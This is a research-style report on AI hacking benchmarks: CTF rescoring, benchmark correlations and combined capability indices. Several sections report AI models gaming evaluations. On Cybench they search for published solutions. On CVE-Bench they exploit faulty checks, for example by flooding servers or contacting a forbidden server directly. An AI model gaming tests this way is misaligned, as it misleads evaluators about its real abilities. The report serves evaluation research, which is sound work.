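Milner and colleagues rescored the models, giving credit only for demonstrated attacks, and every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percent. These figures must be percentage points, because the rule removes credit for 286 of the 1,056 flags. That is 27 percent of the flags but 20 percent of all attempts, and only the second figure falls within that range.

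The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60 for the four suites together. With six models, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 could mean that the top model drops to fourth, the three below it each move up one place, and the last two swap.

The rankings changed a lot for two scores calculated from the same runs, probably because the models were close together to begin with. The largest and smallest cuts differ by 5.2 points, so two models can have changed places only if their original scores were less than 5.2 points apart. The standard error of a single score near 74 percent on 240 challenges is 2.8 points, so some of the original rankings were little better than chance.

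For single suites, the correlation ranged from −0.06 on Hack The Box to 0.88 on Cybench. With six models, the 95 percent intervals overlap considerably, running from −0.83 to 0.79 for Hack The Box and from 0.24 to 0.99 for Cybench. The models recovered a median of 87 percent of the Hack The Box flags, which leaves little room to tell them apart, so a small correction can change their order. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, but its ranking held up best. A suite can therefore overstate every model's ability and still rank the models fairly well.

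The correction depended much more on the suite than on the model. The suite explained 3.7 percent of the variation in corrections across attempts, about 17 times as much as expected by chance, while the model explained 0.2 percent, less than expected by chance. If every model loses the same number of points on a suite, the suite's Pearson correlation with any real-vulnerability benchmark does not change.

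The rule is also too strict for this purpose. Of the 286 flags that lost credit, experts had confirmed that the model worked out 115 by reasoning, which is a real skill. Milner and colleagues don't report how the models rank when those 115 flags count, so some of the changes in rank may have nothing to do with unearned points.

Removing bad challenges would not solve the problem. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40 percent had both demonstrated attacks and other solutions, and only five exposed their flag to all six models. Milner and colleagues also tried a simple keyword check on the command that produced the flag. It marked 28 percent of demonstrated attacks and 29 percent of unsupported flags as suspect, so a person or a model has to read the whole transcript to tell them apart.

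### Cybench with web search

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench and gave them tools for searching and reading the web. Of the models' 210 passes, 78 (37.1 percent) involved cheating. All but one model cheated at least once. In nearly every case, the model had searched for a published solution to the challenge. Looking up a general technique didn't count as cheating.

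A pass counts as cheated here if its transcript contains a cheating attempt, whether or not the attempt produced the flag, so the figure doesn't mean that 37 percent of the flags came from cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues list passes and clean passes (those without cheating) for every model, which is enough to calculate a rank correlation. It is 0.91 across the 22 models. Some models still moved a long way. GPT-5.4 fell from joint ninth to joint fifteenth, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. The four models at the top had almost the same number of passes but very different numbers of clean ones:

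| Model | Passes, no warning | Clean, no warning | Clean, told not to cheat | Clean, threatened with failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

The last two columns come from repeat runs with added instructions. Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes with no warning and 20, the most of any model, when the instructions forbade cheating. Each model ran only once per condition, but Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can move a score by about 4 tasks, well below this rise of 12. Without the warning, Opus 4.8 had looked up answers it could have worked out.

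The same seems to hold for the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions, taken as a group. When the instructions forbade cheating, their cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, but their clean passes rose by almost as much, so total passes fell only from 205 to 204.

These results bear on whether to correct a CTF score for cheating before using it as a forecast. The number of clean passes under the threat of failure is a reasonable measure of what each model can do without cheating. It correlates at 0.91 with the uncorrected number of passes from the first runs, but at only 0.86 with the number of clean passes from those runs. With the milder instruction, the figures are 0.84 and 0.77. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that counting every cheated pass as a failure made the score a better guide to ability.

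### Why CAISI counted so few

In 2025, CAISI searched its own old Cybench transcripts and found successful cheating in 0.3 percent of them. This figure is lower than Dreadnode's partly because it is a share of all runs, including failed ones. Measured the same way, Dreadnode's rate is 15 percent (78 cheated passes in 506 runs), still about 50 times as high as CAISI's.

Differences in tools explain much of the rest. Dreadnode's models had a search engine, while CAISI's had to reach the internet through ordinary commands. The models also differed. CAISI's sample included many from 2024 and early 2025, and only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded in using a published solution. CAISI counted a case only if cheating led to the solution, and people confirmed each one. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a fairly demanding screening process. Three reviewer models read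 each transcript alongside the intended solution, and CAISI reported a case only if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. CAISI calls the result a lower bound.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain the gap with CAISI, whose Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up solutions either. CAISI has since added rules against it, and its hacking tests now allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved sites.

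More recent models do try to cheat in other testers' set-ups. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked attempted to cheat on its flag-based tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and they know of no successful cheating in those scores.

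### Old challenges and live ones

Blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from using a solution that was in its training data, and transcript audits are poor at detecting this. A model that carries out a remembered attack against the target looks just like one that invented the attack, so CTF-ABACUS would count its flag as earned. The nine remembered flags in that audit are only those that the model recited without attacking anything.

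Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered models in five competitions as they took place in 2025, before anyone had published solutions to the challenges. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses each, with three attempts per challenge. They also ran the same six combinations on 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges from 2017 to 2023. The average success rate was 14.4 percent on the old challenges and 6.3 percent on the live ones.

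| Model and harness | Old challenges (%) | Live challenges (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Memory may explain part of the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions' difficulty ratings and found them roughly similar, though they consider this a coarse check.

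When two of the models were told to ignore anything they remembered about the challenges, their combined success rate fell from 13.6 to 9.7 percent, or from 49 to 35 solved out of 360. The drop could be due to chance, and the instruction may have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. Giving the D-CIPHER harness a search tool raised its success rate from 12.6 to 24.1 percent, and the transcripts contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or a solution.

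The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, which would happen by chance one time in six. Across the six combinations, the rank correlation is 0.82, although three tied on the live challenges with about nine solves each. As with the rescoring on Cybench, the old challenges seem to have inflated every model's score by a similar factor. All three models are now old, and newer ones could have memorised different amounts.

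### Faulty checks on real vulnerabilities

Real-vulnerability benchmarks usually check for an effect on the target, and a model may be able to cause that effect without the intended attack.

The makers of CVE-Bench and other researchers wrote a checklist for benchmarks of AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to CVE-Bench and reports two flaws in how the benchmark scored attacks. One CVE-Bench check was meant to confirm that the model had extracted data from a database, but it passed any run in which a particular command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed the command. This overstated success by up to 32.5 percent. Another check was meant to confirm that the website had contacted a forbidden server, but the model could contact that server itself. Fixing this second flaw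 lowered success rates by up to 10 percent. The makers noticed it because an agent running GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept solving a difficult task.

The exact size of the error is uncertain. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) says the first repair affects nine tasks and the second affects three. Nine of the 40 tasks are worth 22.5 percentage points and three are worth 7.5, so neither reported drop can be in percentage points on the full benchmark. Either the faults affected more tasks than the post lists, or the reported percentages measure something else.

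Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench requires the model to retrieve specific data from the database and blocks direct access to the forbidden server. It also fixes two tasks that had accepted a failed login as a success and one that had let anyone open the administrator's page. The benchmark generates new secret values for each installation, so models can't have memorised them. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 for GPT-5.6. Unless OpenAI made similar repairs itself, the model's scores of around 90 percent may include points earned through these flaws.

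CAISI's audit also found successful cheating in 4.8 percent of runs on its own edition of CVE-Bench, 16 times the rate on Cybench. Models had knocked the server offline with a flood of data instead of exploiting the flaw. If models succeeded in about 46 percent of the audited runs, the average in CAISI's December 2025 table, about one in ten successes came from cheating. The cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where CAISI found several models using the same loopholes. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions now state that a model fails if it causes the effect without exploiting the described flaw.

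CyberGym also credits some unintended solutions. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, in which the benchmark accepted 1,286 crashing inputs. They concluded that 89 triggered a flaw other than the intended one and that there was too little evidence to judge another 10. The benchmark can accept inputs that trigger the wrong flaw because the patched version of a program often includes repairs to other flaws. Without those 99 inputs, the score falls from 85.3 to 78.8 percent. A language model made many of these judgements, and nobody has checked them independently.

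*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts only attacks that use the intended flaw. This rule removed 31 percent of Mythos Preview's successes and 58 percent of Opus 4.6's, but the two models stayed in the same order.

A tester worried about attackers should still count successes that used a flaw other than the intended one, such as the crashes CyberGym rejected. The tester should exclude successes that came from flooding a server, because flooding doesn't show that a model can exploit anything.

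### Would corrections bring the two kinds of test closer?

They could do either. Unearned points on only one of the tests usually act like noise and lower the correlation, so removing them should raise it. But if the same models take shortcuts on both tests, the shortcuts create agreement of their own. CAISI warns that a comparison may partly measure how willing each model is to ignore ambiguous rules. Four invented models show how far this can go:

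| Model | CTF, earned | Real flaws, earned | Shortcut points on each | CTF score | Real-flaw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

The models' published scores on the two types of benchmark have a correlation of 0.80, but an audit would remove it, because the scores they earned have a correlation of zero.

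In CAISI's 2025 scores, unearned points may instead have lowered the correlation between Cybench and CVE-Bench. Opus 4 did far better on CVE-Bench than its Cybench score predicted, and it was one of the models that had passed CVE-Bench tasks without using the intended flaw. If it passed one of the 15 tasks that way, its corrected score would be 60.0 instead of 66.7, and the correlation would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. This is only an illustration, because the audited runs may not be the ones behind the published scores, and other models may have gained points in the same way.

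Six models appear in both Dreadnode's audit and the ExploitGym results, which allows a rough direct test.

| Model | Cybench passes (of 23) | Clean passes | Clean, threatened with failure | ExploitGym successes (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 17 | 7 |
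| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Rank correlation with ExploitGym | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

One way of correcting for cheating raises the correlation slightly and the other lowers it. With six models, a true correlation of zero would often produce values between about −0.8 and 0.8, so none of these differences is meaningful. Leaving out GPT-5.4, which did poorly on Cybench and well on ExploitGym, changes the three correlations to 0.46, 0.79 and 0.21. The comparison is also weak because the models ran in different harnesses, the ExploitGym runs had safeguards switched off, and Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training.

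*CyberEvolver* is one of the few papers to compare capture-the-flag scores with scores on a repaired version of CVE-Bench. It reports results for four open-weight models on NYU CTF Bench and CVE-Bench version 2.1, and their pass@1 scores correlate at 0.92 in the zero-day setting and 0.95 in the one-day setting. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Kimi-K2.5, which scored well ahead on both benchmarks, while the other three models scored too close together to rank. These models were not tested on version 1.0, so the effect of the repairs on the correlation is unknown.

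No published audit has examined both CTF suites and real-vulnerability benchmarks using the same models in the same harness. Milner and colleagues measured how rescoring changes the ranking of six models on CTF suites, but they didn't test those models on a real-vulnerability benchmark. Zhu and colleagues measured how much faulty checks inflated CVE-Bench scores, but not whether fixing the checks changed the ranking of models. The CyberGym audit covers only one model, which lost 6.5 points, so it is unknown whether other models would lose more or less.

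## Combined indices that treat hacking ability as one quantity

Few models have been tested on both a CTF suite and a real-vulnerability benchmark under the same conditions. CAISI and Epoch AI work around this by combining results from many hacking tests into one score per model. Their indices can rank models that have no test in common, but only by assuming that a single ability underlies success on both CTF challenges and real vulnerabilities.

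### Ability and difficulty from the same results

Item response theory, which comes from the study of school exams, works out each task's difficulty from the test results instead of from human working time. A task that strong models fail must be hard, and a model that solves hard tasks must be strong. CAISI uses the curve behind time horizons with its steepness fixed at 1, so a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

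P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Take two invented models, a CTF puzzle and a real flaw:

| Model | Puzzle (δ = 0) | Real flaw (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| B (θ = 0) | 50% | 12% |

A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's on both tasks. In practice, the tester works backwards from the percentages in the table. Only the differences between the values matter, so the tester can set B's ability to zero and calculate the other three.

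Suppose a third model attempts only the puzzle and solves it 62 percent of the time. Its ability must then be 0.5, so the formula predicts, from its CTF score alone, that it will exploit the real flaw 18 percent of the time.

The forecast depends on the models ranking in the same order on both tasks. If A and B had swapped scores on the real flaw, no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce the results. The best fit would give the two models nearly the same ability and predict that each would score roughly 60 percent on the puzzle and 20 percent on the real flaw. Anyone who saw only the abilities would think A and B performed equally well on both tasks.

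### CAISI's cyber scale

CAISI fits its cyber scale to results from Cybench, CVE-Bench, CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, separately from its overall capability scale. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving any given task, so model A in the example would score 174 points higher than model B. CAISI chose the one-ability formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

Keeping the two older tests in the calculation lets CAISI compare models from different years. On the cyber scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

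CAISI also uses the formula to fill in missing results, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive. For example, if a model attempts 100 of the 285 challenges, CAISI can estimate its ability from those results and use the formula to calculate its chance of solving each of the other 185. The sum of those chances is the expected number of further successes.

This use of the assumption is fairly safe because the attempted and missing tasks are of the same kind. CAISI could have estimated V4 Pro's missing ExploitBench score the same way, but left that entry blank.

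When tests rank models differently, a model's place in a combined index depends on how much weight each test gets. For the overall scale in its May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each subject area and to each benchmark within it. CAISI doesn't say whether the four hacking tests also counted equally. In the July results, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the CTF suite but did worse on ExploitBench. Based on the odds on those two tests alone, GPT-5.5 would rank higher only if the CTF suite counted about three times as much as ExploitBench.

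### Epoch AI's index of June 2026

Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks. They include Cybench, AISI's and OpenAI's CTF challenges, CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and several cyber ranges, and even one test of defensive work. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fit whole benchmark scores instead of single tasks:

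expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model and say they used one for simplicity.

Because the curve runs up to 100 percent, Epoch AI rescaled the benchmarks where a perfect score is impossible. It set CyberGym's maximum at 95 percent and ExploitGym's at 65 percent, or about 584 of the 898 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym therefore count as 27 percent instead of 17.5 percent. Epoch AI found that any ExploitGym maximum of 50 percent or more gave similar results.

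On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap of about 4 months between the two models is uncertain.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Cybench and CyberGym contributed little because Mythos Preview was close to the maximum on both.

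This follows from the formula, in which scores flatten as they approach 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 48 to 72 percent. A rise from 165 to 170 would lift the score only from 98 to 99 percent, a change that a single faulty task could hide. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the same problem with a toy model of a hard mathematics test, where a score of 50 percent gives a capability estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95 percent gives 176 ± 4.

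None of the four tests that contributed most is a CTF suite. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on AISI's expert CTF tasks and on CTF-Archive, where both models still had room to improve. The 7-month lead therefore mostly reflects an advantage in developing exploits and carrying out long attacks. It might have been smaller with a different set of unsaturated tests.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* to calling any model a big leap, because no known scale of AI capability has equal steps. Expressing a model's lead in months avoids arbitrary units, but Epoch AI still has to assume that ability would otherwise have risen in a straight line on its scale. If the top of the scale were stretched differently, the same scores would give a different number of months.

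Epoch AI has since enlarged the index, and the current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to those in its general capability index, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. The method scales hacking ability so that it rises at the same pace as general capability. The index can therefore show a jump by one model, but not whether hacking is improving faster than AI as a whole.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses the index to compare GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, with closed models. A single figure can hide differences between tasks. For example, AISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on a simulated network than on short tasks.

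### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI considers these separate abilities and says public benchmarks mostly measure exploitation. CyberGym's standard setting, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all give the model a description of the flaw. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. However, BountyBench's Detect task, which agents mostly failed in 2025, and Vals AI's newer crash tasks both test the ability to find flaws.

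Epoch AI had to rely largely on reports from companies that had used Mythos Preview to assess how well it finds flaws. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These reports have the same weakness as the counts of published vulnerabilities, because Anthropic supported the search with free usage. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

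Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding them mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Skill at writing exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

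A CTF puzzle usually requires both finding and exploiting a flaw, but in a small program that is certain to contain one. A model that was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them would fail most puzzles. It could still be very useful to an attacker who writes exploits by hand, so its low CTF score would be falsely reassuring.

The list of abilities could be longer. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* points out that finding and exploiting flaws in a web application seen only from outside is very different from doing so on a workstation running known software. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* counts vulnerability research and exploitation as one of five capabilities that a full operation needs, alongside reconnaissance, avoiding detection, social engineering and planning.

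### Reasons to expect one ability

Scores on most AI benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of general benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI notes that part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a cause is that all language models first learn by predicting internet text, and this shared training may matter more than anything developers add later. This is less convincing for hacking in 2026, because training after that first stage improved Kimi K3's exploit development so much.

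### Models that do better on one kind of test

Ho and colleagues looked for specialisation by comparing actual scores with those their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores, finding the weighted sums that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as expected of a measure of general capability. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tasks in which the model acts as an agent and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models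 with the highest scores on this second sum were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

This fits CAISI's 2025 results, in which Opus 4 kept up with GPT-5 on real software but trailed it on mathematics and Cybench. The post gives two possible explanations for why a single number works as well as it does. Either one deep ability determines performance on every task, or abilities are separate and developers improve them all because customers want them all. In the second case, CTF scores would predict exploit scores only while developers trained models for both. The prediction could fail for a model whose developer deliberately held back exploit training, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

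### The errors a one-ability fit leaves

Ho and colleagues' check also works for hacking tests. CAISI doesn't publish the gaps between models' actual scores and those its cyber scale predicts, but its July scores allow a rough estimate. This estimate converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and averages each model's two log-odds to get its ability. It treats ExploitBench as harder than the CTF suite by the same amount for every model. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below the predicted score.

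| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +5.7 | −6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | +1.7 | −1.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | −3.8 | +3.5 |
| Mythos Preview | −4.0 | +4.5 |

With only two tests, a model that scores higher than predicted on one always scores lower than predicted on the other. The size of the errors matters, and so does which models have them. With a cautious standard error of 4.7 points for ExploitBench, chance would produce errors this large about one time in 40.

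By the same calculation, both OpenAI models in CAISI's 2025 results, GPT-5 and gpt-oss, scored higher than predicted on Cybench, and Opus 4 scored lower. Across the two years, all three OpenAI models did relatively better on CTF puzzles, and all three Claude models did relatively better on real vulnerabilities.

Six models are too few to show that a second ability exists. The loopholes in CVE-Bench and the different budget limits of the 2026 tests could also have contributed to the pattern.

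### Fitting two abilities

A more direct test gives every model one ability for puzzles, θ₁, and another for real flaws, θ₂:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − δ)))

The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how much a task depends on each ability. An analyst can set a₂ to zero for CTF tasks and a₁ to zero for real-vulnerability tasks, and estimate how closely θ₁ and θ₂ correlate across models. A correlation near 1 would mean that one ability is enough to describe both kinds of task. This correlation, unlike one between raw scores, accounts for the noise in each test.

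Adding abilities to a formula never worsens its fit to the results used to fit it, so the analyst should hold out some results and check which version predicts them better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this check to a safety benchmark. It also tests whether one common factor could explain the results, and fits versions whose abilities researchers named in advance.

Several groups have tried more than one ability on AI benchmarks in general:

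- Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. It predicted hidden answers correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark.
- Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly, and three explained 77 percent.
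- *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) predicted left-out scores much better with four abilities than with one. But it had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and its repeated runs settled on the same four abilities only after its makers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones.

These results are weak evidence about hacking. Safety benchmarks measure how readily a model refuses, and developers set that separately from skill, so more than one factor is expected. The four-ability index included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models. Ai2 also warns that the abilities it finds depend on which benchmarks are included.

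Hacking may also need a different formula from the one above, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. An attacker who can't find a flaw can't exploit it, however skilled they are at exploits, so multiplying the chances of success at each step may be more realistic for a complete attack. A version of the four-ability index in which a task needs every ability at once was tried, but the calculation did not converge.

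*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a model with a single ability to the results of 11 agents on 250 security tasks. Every agent had attempted every task four times, so the ranking followed the agents' average scores, and the fit mainly showed how hard the tasks were. The model gave even the strongest agent less than a 50% chance of solving each of 66 tasks. *CWE-bench* did not test whether adding a second ability would predict the results better.

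No published study appears to have estimated separate abilities for CTF puzzles and real vulnerabilities. Some of the data exist, including task-by-task Cybench results for the eight models that Zhang and colleagues first tested. But the same models would also have to be tested on real vulnerabilities, and more tasks per model can't make up for a small number of models. CAISI used 35 models for its overall scale, and scores for that many on both kinds of test would give a far more precise estimate of the correlation than the seven models from 2025 could.
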